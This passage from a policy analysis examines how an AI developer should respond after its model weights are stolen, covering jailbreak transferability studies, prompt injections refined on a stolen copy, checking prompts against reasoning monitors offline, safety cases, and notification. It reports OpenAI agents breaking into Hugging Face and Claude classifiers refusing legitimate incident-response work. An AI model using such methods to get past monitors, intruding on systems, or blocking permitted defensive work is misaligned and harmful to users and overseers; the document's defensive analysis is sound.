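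Jailbreaks can degrade the answers the recipient gets, but the loss seems to be small for the strongest models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% of its benchmark performance while jailbroken. They work at Anthropic, which has little reason to exaggerate how useful its jailbroken models are.

Customers also let hosted models read their email, browse the web and spend money. Attackers can't reach those customers by running the stolen copy, but they can use it to refine a prompt injection until it works, then leave the text where a customer's agent will read it.

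The objection becomes stronger if the holder publishes the weights. Outside companies may then host the copy without its safeguards, and people with no hardware can rent it cheaply instead of buying a jailbreak for the original. Even then, attackers would still have reason to target customers' agents. So the service needs protecting except perhaps when a state keeps the copy to itself, and the developer usually can't tell whether that is so.

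### How well attacks carry over

If the stolen model is still in service, its trained refusals offer little protection against anyone holding a copy. The two sets of weights are identical, so a prompt that gets past the refusals on the copy should also work on the live model, apart from the effects of the system prompt and random variation between answers. Nobody has published a test of this with a stolen closed model. Researchers have instead built attacks using full access to one model's weights (white-box access) and sent them to a different model that they could only query (black-box access).

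The idea became well known in 2023, when Zou and colleagues showed that prompts built on open models also worked on closed ones. *From Models to Services* (2026) gives their success rates as 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4. Both models are out of date, and later results are much lower.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested five methods of this type on 100 harmful requests and compared them with simply asking, allowing up to fifteen attempts per request in both cases. On GPT-3.5, the methods succeeded on 74 to 100% of requests, but simply asking succeeded on 56%, so some of the methods' success there probably came from the model's weakness. On GPT-4o, the methods succeeded on 8 to 16% of requests, against 7% for simply asking. On Claude Sonnet 4, four of the methods succeeded on 2 to 5%, no better than the 5% for simply asking, while the fifth succeeded on 44%.

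Given that 44%, the averages are less reassuring than they look, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Luo and Han also found that prompts that disguise the request, which don't require access to any model's weights, did better on both models. The best of them reached 98% on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4, though it was allowed more attempts (36).

Tests on later models are just as mixed. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), every earlier method failed completely on GPT-5, while a new one succeeded 18.67% of the time. *JailBound* (2026) built its prompts on an open model with 14 billion parameters and reported transfer rates of 17.5% to Claude Opus 4.5 and 32.9% to GPT-5.1. Specially made images gave attackers little or no help. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) got harmful answers from GPT-5 26% of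 the time with such an image and 24% without one. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 20% with the image and 30% without it. These experiments used different requests and different ways of judging success, so the numbers don't form a trend.

Attacks on agents seem to carry over from one model to another even less. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed 2,809 attacks against 14 models handling payments. Only 83 caused an unauthorised transfer on any model. Of those, 43 worked on exactly one model and none worked on more than five. These figures exclude the test's final level, where the agent's own instructions were to comply.

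Attack prompts often transfer poorly between models, but this doesn't protect a live service from attackers who hold a copy of its model. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that attack prompts overfit the model they come from, meaning that they depend on details of its particular weights. This makes them less effective against other models, but the live model and the stolen copy share those details.

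Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this more directly in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They sent 10,329 adversarial prompts to 20 open models and compared how each pair of models represented harmless text internally. Attacks never transferred weakly between models that represented it very similarly. After they trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, attacks built on the imitator worked better on the original. Someone who has only distilled a model therefore gets a little of the advantage a thief has from holding a copy as similar to the target as possible.

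The size of the source model also affects how well attacks transfer. The image study attributed its poor results partly to using a source model about a tenth the size of its targets or smaller, because it lacked the computing power for a bigger one. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that attacks developed on stronger open models often worked on smaller ones, but that the largest model was much more resistant to attacks developed on smaller or different models. A stolen frontier model is the best source an attacker could have for developing attacks on smaller models in the same family and, to a lesser degree, on other companies' models.

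### What a retrained model inherits

The developer can change the live model so that it no longer matches the stolen copy, but would need to work out how much change is enough.

Light retraining of the live model does little to stop attacks developed on the stolen copy. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters for five different tasks each. They used the starting models' weights to build attack prompts, then sent these to fine-tuned versions on which they had not been tested. The prompts worked for 63 to 89% of harmful requests, depending on the starting model. When the fine-tuned versions were also trained on human preferences, the method behind much safety training, the rate was still 54 to 76%. Circuit breaking, the defence that failed in the biology experiments described earlier, lowered the rate only to 52 to 67%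 on the four models where they tried it.

This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow changes to what a model already learned. A company often builds several products on one pretraining run, the long and expensive first stage of training. Weaknesses that a thief finds in one stolen product may therefore exist in all the others, including versions the company hasn't released.

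Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated the effects of pretraining and safety training. They pretrained three models on each of 25 mixtures of training data, then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in a different order. This gave them 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. They sent each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, collected 20 answers to each prompt, and measured how closely pairs of models agreed on which prompts worked, with a correlation of 1 meaning perfect agreement.

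Two models from the same pretraining run had an average correlation of 0.984, so repeating the safety training left the weak spots almost unchanged. A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation to 0.811, and changing the data too lowered it only slightly more, to 0.779. The best of 91 attack templates stayed the best in 67% of model pairs after repeated safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run.

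Another result from Chang and colleagues suggests that a new pretraining run would not solve the problem. They took the tenth of prompts that worked most often on one model and tried them on others. The prompts worked 99.4% as often on a model from the same run and 93.1% as often on a model from a new one. A new run changes which attack is best, but most of the strong attacks still work. For large models, it would also take months and, by the 2024 estimates RAND cited, cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

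The models were tiny by commercial standards, though, and Chang and colleagues repeated the safety training without trying to improve it. A developer can improve it, because it has the same weights as the holder and probably more computing power. It can run the same offline search, collect the prompts that work, and train the live model against them, as Company C did with the leaked model in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario. The developer won't find everything the holder finds, but it can repeat the cycle every few weeks.

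Waiting for the next model version to stop these attacks is less reliable. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that attacks succeeded less often on newer models within a family. But in the red-team study of Anthropic's models, 2.72% of the attacks run against all three models succeeded on Fable 5 and 8.19% on its successor, Fable 5.1. *APort Vault* concluded that a customer who switches models to avoid a known attack would probably escape that attack but gain no general protection.

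Tan and colleagues propose a cheaper repair. The developer secretly rearranges the numbers inside its starting model without changing the model's answers, then fine-tunes from the rearranged version. In their tests, this cut the success rate of their attack to between 18 and 31%, with no noticeable loss in ordinary performance. The result is surprising because the old attacks must still work on the rearranged model before fine-tuning, so the protection has to arise during fine-tuning. Somebody should replicate the result on a large model before a developer relies on it.

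### Replacing the classifiers

If a thief took only the main model's weights, the classifiers become the most important barrier on the live service, because the thief can practise against everything else. In the GPT-5 experiment, the model had in many cases already begun to write a harmful answer when a separate detection layer cut it off.

A classifier's strength depends partly on attackers having to send it live requests to learn what it blocks, so the developer should replace it if the thief took a copy. Angell and colleagues argue for external classifiers partly because a company can upgrade them without changing the main model. Classifiers are usually much smaller than the models they protect, so training a new one probably takes days or weeks.

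The new classifier should differ from the old one in more than its training examples. If classifiers behave like the models Chang and colleagues studied, one fine-tuned again from the same starting model would miss mostly the same prompts. Nobody seems to have tested this for classifiers, but starting from a different model is an inexpensive precaution. Another is to keep a never-used spare classifier on separate storage, ready for a team to switch on within hours. The experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked incident-response playbooks third among the most cost-effective projects in AI security, and such a playbook could naturally include a spare classifier.

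Until the replacement is ready, the developer can make the old classifier stricter, but this will block more legitimate requests. If a service handles 100 million requests a day, wrongly blocking another 0.1% of them turns away 100,000. Some of those will come from defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, guardrails on Claude models blocked Hugging Face's attempts at reverse engineering because they looked like an attack, so the company used open-weight models to help investigate, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

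Adding a different kind of check may reduce the model's usefulness less than tightening an existing one. Luo and Han compared 15 defences that screen requests, rewrite them or screen the answers. None was best against every attack, but well-chosen combinations made models much safer with little loss of usefulness. An attacker who has stolen one of the checks would still have to get past the others on the live service.

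### Hidden reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers of closed models commonly show customers only a summary of this reasoning, or none of it. This makes the model harder to distil and gives attackers less information about why a request failed.

An attacker who holds the weights can read all the reasoning the model writes before it answers. This speeds up the offline search for prompts that get past refusals, since the reasoning often mentions the rule that led to a refusal. Some developers also monitor this reasoning on the live service for signs of misuse, and the attacker can check on the stolen copy beforehand whether a prompt would produce any such signs.

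The developer can no longer hide the stolen model's reasoning from anyone who has the copy. Hiding it on the live service still makes sense, because competitors and ordinary attackers don't have the copy. A successor model's reasoning will be secret at first, but if the successor comes from the same pretraining run, the copy may be a fair guide to how it reasons.

### Accounts, limits and keys

Account bans don't depend on the weights being secret, so they still work on anyone who uses the live service, including someone using a jailbreak bought from whoever holds the stolen copy. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

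Rate limits still restrict how much one account can extract, but they no longer slow the search for jailbreaks, because attackers can search on their own copy of the model. The developer can respond by closing accounts after fewer violations, though it will then close more accounts by mistake.

Credentials are simpler to handle, and the security team will normally have replaced the internal ones in the first hours. Replacing customers' keys takes longer because each customer has to update its own software, and canceling them all at once will disrupt thousands of businesses.

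Some developers use a secret key to watermark their models' text so that they can recognise it later. In a common design, the key selects a favoured half of the vocabulary, with a different split for each token, and the software makes the model more likely to choose from that half. Ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A passage with 140 is more than five standard deviations above that, which would almost never happen by chance.

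The watermark key is normally part of the serving software, not the weights, so stealing only the weights doesn't compromise the watermark on the live service. The stolen copy runs without it. If the thief also took the key, anyone who has it can check whether edited text still carries the mark, or add the mark to text the developer's model never wrote. Changing the key takes hours or days. The developer should keep the old key for checking older text, but if a passage could have been written after the theft, a match with that key is no longer good evidence of where it came from.

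### Private data in the weights

Models memorise some of their training data, which can include names, addresses and passwords left in public code. On a live service, the model refuses to recite personal details, filters catch some that slip through, and repeated probing attracts attention, but someone with the weights can avoid all of these safeguards.

Attackers can also use a membership inference attack to test whether a particular text was in the training data, even if the model would never recite it. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on, and anyone with the weights can compute those probabilities exactly for as many texts as they like. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), which is about openly released models, lists this as a way that weights can leak personal information. It is unclear how much a large closed model would reveal, and a high probability may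 only mean that the text is predictable.

The developer can't take back the data that the model memorised, but it can search its own copy for passwords and access keys and have their owners cancel them. Customers who fine-tuned the model on their own records need to know quickly if their versions were stolen, because a model can memorise a small private dataset after repeated training on it. European law gives companies 72 hours to notify regulators of most personal data breaches, although it isn't settled when a model's weights count as personal data. For future models, the developer can remove duplicates and personal details from the training data, which reduces memorisation but doesn't eliminate it.

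The table sorts the safeguards by how the theft affects them. The repair times are rough estimates because companies rarely publish the actual figures.

| Safeguard | After the theft | Repair | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account bans | survive intact | close accounts after fewer violations | hours |
| Rate limits | survive intact, but no longer slow the search for jailbreaks | review answers as well as failed attempts | days |
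| Classifiers the thief didn't take | survive intact and matter more | add different kinds of check | days to weeks |
| Watermark key the thief didn't take | survives intact | none needed | none |
| Trained refusals | need replacing | train against jailbreaks found on the developer's own copy | weeks, then repeated |
| Classifiers the thief took | need replacing | switch to a spare, or train one from a different starting model | hours with a spare, otherwise days to weeks |
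| Watermark key the thief took | needs replacing | issue a new key and keep the old one for older text | hours to days |
| Passwords and access keys | need replacing | revoke and reissue | hours for internal keys, longer for customers' |
| Hidden reasoning | lost for the stolen model | none until a new model replaces it | months |
| Private data memorised in training | lost | cancel exposed passwords and warn the people affected | the data itself can't be recovered |

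## Safety claims and access rules that assumed secrecy

Before releasing a powerful model, a developer usually publishes its reasons for thinking the release is safe. Some of those reasons hold only while nobody else has the weights. After a confirmed theft, the developer has to find and correct the claims that depended on secrecy, and revisit decisions based on them, such as whether to sell the model and which requests to refuse.

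### A safety case that loses a premise

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), safety cases for frontier models typically rely on arguments about inability, control or alignment. An inability argument is that the model lacks the dangerous skill. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had that skill. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

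Suppose a company claims that large-scale misuse of its model is unlikely. A simple control argument for the claim might go like this:

- The hosted service blocks almost every attempt at misuse. Outside testers spent weeks trying to get past its safeguards and mostly failed.
- Nobody outside the company has the weights. The company checked its access logs, and an auditor reviewed its security.
- Anyone who wants to misuse the model has to use the hosted service or run a copy.

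After the theft, the company's safety argument can no longer assume that nobody else has the weights. The rest of the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that large-scale misuse through the hosted service is unlikely. Large-scale misuse of the model may still be unlikely, perhaps because the thief never shares the copy, but the company no longer has an argument for that.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people a year seriously try to get dangerous help from the model, and the service stops 999 of them. Now suppose 20 of the 1,000 get the stolen copy, which has no filters and which they can retrain not to refuse, and all 20 succeed. The other 980 still use the service, and about one of them succeeds, for a total of about 21. Making the service ten times harder to get past would only reduce the total to about 20. The company can't make its original safety claim true again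 by improving the service, because nearly all the remaining misuse happens through the stolen copy.

The theft also weakens the claim about the service. The testers had no copy of the model to practise on, and an attacker who has one may get through much more often. If one in 100 of the 980 now succeeds, the total is about 30. The company needs to repeat its tests with testers who have the weights.

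Claims about what the model can't do remain the most reliable after a theft, provided the company tested a version that had been trained further and no longer refused requests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Claims that the model won't attempt harm on its own remain true of the developer's version, but whoever has the stolen copy can train it to behave differently.

| Claim | Evidence | After the theft |
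|---|---|---|
| The hosted service blocks almost every attempt at misuse | outside testers mostly failed to get past the safeguards | uncertain until testers with the weights repeat the work |
| Nobody outside the company has the weights | access logs and a security audit | false |
| Large-scale misuse of the model is unlikely | service tests, access logs and the audit | unsupported |
| The model can't help a novice make a biological weapon | tests without refusals and with further training | stands, up to the budget the testers used |
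| The model can't help a novice make a biological weapon | tests of the released version only | unsupported |
| The model won't attempt harm on its own | tests of the developer's version | stands for that version only |

The company can build a new safety case from what it learns about who holds the stolen copy. If an intelligence agency reported that a state laboratory had the copy and kept it on an isolated network, that would support a claim that criminals and amateurs don't have the model. The claim would become false if the laboratory sold the copy or lost it to another thief, so the company should set a date to review it.

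The company might also argue that the stolen copy adds little risk because an open-weight model is nearly as capable. That is a fair argument that the theft did little damage, but it isn't evidence that misuse is unlikely, since the open-weight model may be dangerous too.

### What the published policies cover

Most leading developers publish a policy on catastrophic risks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These policies usually set thresholds of danger and specify the protections a model needs once it crosses one.

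Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group SaferAI, sort the protections into containment measures, which prevent theft, and deployment measures, such as filters and usage monitoring. Where those fall short, a developer should turn to what they call assurance processes, such as safety cases, which provide positive evidence of safety. But a safety case that relies on containment, as in the example above, will fail when containment does, which is when the developer needs it.

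They also think that a developer that can't reach the required level of protection should commit to pausing development or deployment until it can. That rule makes sense while the developer has the only copy of the weights. After a theft, a pause stops the developer and its customers but not whoever holds the stolen copy.

Stelling and colleagues scored the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A policy combining the best commitments from all twelve would have scored 54%. The scores are for written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice. Many policies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing. After a theft, that wording would let a developer do almost anything and give outsiders little to hold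 it to.

Anthropic logs changes to its policy, which makes the policy easier to follow over time than most. In a May 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 protections (the levels are unrelated to RAND's), the company described two aims: making models harder to use for catastrophic harm and protecting their weights from theft. The same month, it narrowed what the second aim covered. The level 3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone who cited the revised standard as evidence that nobody else had the weights would have overlooked theft by a skilled employee.

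Two months earlier, Anthropic had added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and said that such models would need more than its level 3 protections. The same government could be both the likely thief and the likely misuser of such a model, so securing the weights matters more than any filter on the hosted service.

In October 2024 the company had also published a non-binding list of planned security controls. Employees would need a colleague's approval to get temporary access to the weights, automated systems would watch for unusual access, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders. These controls help prevent or detect a theft, but no item on the list describes what the company would do after one.

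Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around safety roadmaps and risk reports. None of the section headings in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, mentions theft. A risk report is probably the natural place to record a theft, since these reports cover all the company's deployed models. In May, Anthropic also refined its rules for updating a single model's risk assessment between reports, and a theft would be an obvious reason for such an update.

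The developer may have legal reasons to correct its claims. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish their policies and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own policy, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. In the European Union, developers that sign the code of practice under the AI Act must give their policies to the AI Office. A million dollars is a small sum for these companies, and a developer would probably lose more if customers found out it had known for months that a claim was false.

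A developer could reasonably accept weaker security for a skill that society can adapt to. If a model's main danger is that it finds software flaws, defenders can respond to a leak by finding and fixing the flaws faster, perhaps with a similar model. A model that could help create a new pathogen needs stronger protection, because nobody can protect a whole population against one in a few weeks. But defenders can only adapt to a leak they know about. A state that steals a model secretly may have months to use it before defenders speed up their fixes, and many small organisations are slow to install fixes even after a warning. Once the developer has confirmed the theft, the same reasoning suggests that it can help most by giving defenders better tools against cyberattacks.

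### Whether to keep selling the stolen model

Shutting down the hosted model does not affect the stolen copy. In the invented example, it would prevent the few successful misuses that come through the service but not the 20 that come through the copy. It would also cut off every legitimate customer, and some would move to competitors whose safeguards may be worse. So ordinary misuse is a weak reason to withdraw the hosted model.

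A better reason to disclose the theft is the danger to customers whose agents read email or make payments, because whoever has the stolen weights can refine prompt injections on their own copy of the model. Customers who don't know about the theft can't take this risk into account, so a developer that says nothing is accepting it for them.

The danger depends on how quickly the developer can block new attacks. Suppose the holder of the stolen weights finds a working attack every two days, and the developer needs ten days to notice and block each one. On average, five attacks will be working at any moment. If the developer cuts the delay to two days by searching its own copy and finding most of the attacks first, the average falls to one. A company stuck at five has a good case for withdrawing the model until it can block attacks faster, as Company C did in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario.

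The developer can take less drastic steps, such as stopping agents from acting on text from unknown senders or making customers confirm each payment, while leaving ordinary chat unchanged. Those restrictions would annoy businesses that rely on fully automatic agents, but most other customers would hardly notice.

The developer can also bring forward the model's retirement. Customers are used to changing models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on Anthropic, dates the release of Claude Opus 5.5 to 22 September 2026 and that of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November, less than seven weeks later. With a month or two of notice, most businesses could switch at about the cost of a routine upgrade. Chang and colleagues' experiments suggest that many old attacks would still work on the replacement. But whoever holds the stolen weights would no longer have an exact copy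 of the model in service to practise on, and would have to test attacks against the live service, where the developer can see the failures.

If the thief took a model that the developer hadn't released, the developer has to decide whether to release it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the company held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. Holding a model back can give defenders time to prepare before attackers have it. If someone had stolen Mythos in March, the remaining months of delay would have kept it from most defenders but not from the thief. That would be a good reason to give selected defenders early access, but a much weaker reason to release the model to everyone.

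### Which defenders should get withheld features

Developers restrict some uses of their models because attackers could benefit from them, but defenders often need the same uses. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, ran into this problem in July 2026 while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

The agents had exploited two weaknesses in the way the site processes datasets, collected passwords and keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. They left more than 17,000 log entries, according to The Stack's *Hugging Face hacked*. The security team first tried to analyse the logs with commercial frontier models, which meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face didn't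 name the models, but CBS News reported that Claude models were involved. The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also meant that the logs, and the credentials in them, never left the company.

Some developers accept refusals like these for the sake of caution. When Anthropic re-released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on 30 June, it said it had deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. The Stack reports that a request had to "look very clearly safe" to get through. A log full of real attack code can't meet that standard, whoever submits it. The developer could either loosen the classifier for everyone or check who is asking.

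In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic described a tiered system for trusted access. The company would assess how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial the partner's intended use would be, then adjust the standard safeguards for partners who passed.

A theft strengthens the case for such a system. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models, so a security team using GLM-5.2 against someone with a stolen frontier model would have the weaker tool. If the developer keeps refusing to help a hospital's security team read exploit code, it may be denying the team help that the attacker can already get from the stolen model.

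But a theft doesn't give the model to every attacker. A state that keeps its copy secret is one additional attacker, although perhaps a very capable one. Suppose the developer responded by opening the withheld features to a million customers, and one in 10,000 used them to attack somebody. That would add 100 attackers to help defend against one. If it instead opened them to 5,000 vetted security teams, and one in 1,000 was dishonest or lost its password to a criminal, that would add five. The numbers are invented, but trusted organisations do lose credentials, as METR did in March 2026.

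If the holder publishes the weights, anyone who can rent a server has the same features without restrictions, so opening them on the hosted service adds far fewer attackers than it would have before. A developer that had hesitated to extend access beyond vetted teams could then reasonably include most business customers.

The case for opening restricted features is much stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. Defenders need to understand an exploit to block it and repair the flaw, so a model that refuses to discuss exploits is little use to them. Defence against a pathogen depends more on vaccines, treatments and monitoring. Few of the people working on those need step-by-step instructions for making the pathogen, and the few who do can apply for access individually. A developer could therefore widen access to cyber features within days of a theft while keeping its limits on biology unchanged.

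Part of the exposure window may have passed before the developer discovers the theft. If it starts vetting security teams only then, they may get access when the stolen copy's advantage has mostly gone. It would be better to approve a list of teams in advance, starting with those who protect power grids, hospitals and widely used software, and to test that their accounts get past the classifiers. Hugging Face would probably have discovered the problem if it had run such a test with its provider.

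Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and checking a capable model that they can run on their own machines. Trusted access to a hosted model doesn't replace that, since the team would have to send its logs, and any passwords in them, to an outside company. Giving defenders the developer's weights wouldn't solve the problem either, because each additional copy could be stolen. Sensible defenders would use an open-weight model for sensitive logs and the stronger hosted model for questions that don't reveal anything secret.

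### Whether the next model should wait

An intruder who got in once may still know the company's staff, suppliers and software. If the developer trains its next model behind the same defences, it may lose that one as well.

Anthropic has already delayed a model to improve weight security, though as a precaution and not after a theft. In the papers it filed on 26 October 2026 for its share offering, the company disclosed that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of weights and other intellectual property. Anthropic postponed the start of a training run, although NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated news report, called this a pause in training. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company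 warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue.

On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. His reasons, as quoted in Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026), were to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. Tech Trenches argues that the filing and the essay describe the same delay, which seems right, since the dates fit and both cite the security of the weights as a reason.

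Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, describes how the company is using the delay. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect algorithmic secrets. It has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which Claude helps to write. More than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, are moving to alignment, security and related projects.

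After a theft, a developer could use most of this list. The restricted clusters would matter most, because they would make much of what the intruder learned about the old systems obsolete. The count of fixed issues is harder to judge without knowing how many of them an attacker could have used to reach the weights. Replacing outside software with code written by the company's own model might be risky if the thief has that model, because the thief could have the copy write similar programs and study its usual mistakes.

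Unlike Anthropic, the developer would also know how at least one intruder got in. If a criminal group used a stolen password, a few weeks of work might close that route and others like it. If a state recruited an employee or tampered with hardware, six weeks would achieve little. The isolated networks and tighter staff access that Brianna Rosen described are lasting changes in how a company works, and a short delay would only give the developer time to begin them.

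Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than six to twelve months, ABC News reports. Six weeks is about 1.4 months, or roughly 12 to 23% of that lead. A Chinese laboratory that stole the finished model could gain the whole lead at once. Judged by the lead alone, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of such a theft by 12 to 23 percentage points, for instance from 40% to 20%. This calculation leaves out the harm from misuse, which favors waiting, and the ground lost to other American companies, which counts against it. A developer whose weights were just stolen has good reason to estimate a high chance of another theft, so a delay has more room to reduce it.

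The strongest argument against waiting is that the holder won't wait, and a state using the copy for its own AI research might catch up while the developer works on security. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping AI development altogether, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, but he still argues for slowing down. A theft strengthens both arguments, since the rival is now closer and the developer's defences have just failed. A short delay seems right when the developer knows how the thief got in and can close that route in weeks. If it doesn't know, it can't tell how long a delay should be, and it might do better to train a smaller model, or one without the skills that worry it most, until it finds out.

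The restricted cluster needs to be ready before the run gets far, which in practice probably means before it starts. If the developer starts the run first to avoid a delay and improves security during the weeks or months of pretraining, it could still lose snapshots from late in the run, which may be almost as valuable to a thief as the finished weights.

Outsiders would find it hard to check that a company had really waited. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. It still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. It is also unclear whether the delay hurt the company with investors. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of Amodei's announcement, but an index provider was adding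 the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy.

A company's written policy may not settle the question either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. A company that had just had such a model stolen would struggle to claim that its measures were good enough for the next one. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even where the policy doesn't require it. That leaves the decision to a developer that most needs revenue from a new model just after losing one to theft.

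Amodei has proposed legislation that would require companies to assess security risks before training a new frontier model and let regulators block training if they judged the risks unacceptable, according to Mathur. A developer recovering from a theft would then have to convince a regulator that its new defences would keep out the intruder who got past the old ones.

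## Alerting other developers, governments and service providers

Other developers, governments and service providers need to hear about a theft long before any regulator reviews the developer's next training run. The intruder may already be inside another developer's network, the stolen weights may still be on a rented server, and the model may be good at finding flaws in software that hospitals and banks depend on. The developer can't deal with these problems alone, but others can often help if it tells them soon enough and includes the details they need.

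### Who can use the news, and how soon

It makes sense for the developer to first alert whoever will lose the chance to act soonest. After a weight theft, this is usually the police and the hosting companies whose servers the files passed through.

Intruders who steal large files often copy them to a rented server before moving them somewhere safer. A 2,000 GB model takes about four and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second, so a thief who put the files on the server in the morning could move them off it by evening. While the files are there, the hosting company can freeze the server, which may be the only chance to stop the copy from spreading. Even afterwards, the host may know who paid for the server and where the files went next, though many hosts delete such logs within weeks. In the United States, the developer's lawyers can only ask a host to keep its records,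 but the FBI can require it to preserve them for 90 days while agents apply for a court order.

Intelligence agencies probably won't tell the developer everything they learn about the thief, so the developer shouldn't wait to hear back from them before contacting anyone else.

The developer next alerts other developers, because an intruder who got into one laboratory has probably tried others, perhaps through the same supplier. Those developers' security teams can search old logs for the intruder's addresses, tools and methods. They need these details within a day or two, and they can use them without knowing which model the intruder stole.

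Government bodies that test AI models, such as CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain, can check the developer's estimate of the worst the stolen model can do and explain it to officials, who would otherwise have only the company's word for it. They can also test new open-weight models to find out when the exposure window closes. They can start as soon as the developer has its first test results.

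Makers of browsers, operating systems and other software need to know about specific flaws, because a warning that the stolen model is good at attacking browsers gives a browser team nothing to fix. The developer therefore has to use its own copy of the model to search widely used software for flaws, and report them to each maker. Whoever holds the stolen copy can run the same search, though probably on fewer chips. If a single run finds a given flaw 5% of the time, 60 runs will find about 95% of such flaws, and so about 95% of the ones the holder could find. For harder flaws that turn up in only 1% of runs, 60 runs will find about 45%. These rates are invented, but a developer could estimate its own from the first few dozen runs and decide how many more to do.

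Model hubs and cloud companies can look for the stolen copy among the files and customers they host, once the developer has told them what to look for. Organisations that run the vulnerable software need a different message, mostly about installing fixes faster than usual.

### Where to send a warning in late 2026

An American developer has no single government office to report the theft to. The FBI investigates the crime, the NSA tracks foreign hackers, and CISA warns the companies that run essential services. CISA (2025) published a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents between companies, federal agencies and foreign partners, but companies don't have to follow it.

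CAISI, which is part of NIST, is the office most likely to understand what the thief has. The commerce secretary made it the AI industry's main contact in government, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It tests models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to those covered by earlier agreements. It also leads a taskforce with experts from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. A developer that already works with CAISI can reach specialists in most of the relevant dangers through people who know its models. CAISI doesn't investigate crimes, so the developer still has to call the FBI.

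The United States does not seem to have a working centre for sharing warnings among AI companies. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a members' organisation that collects and shares warnings. The White House called for one for AI in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, reported only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

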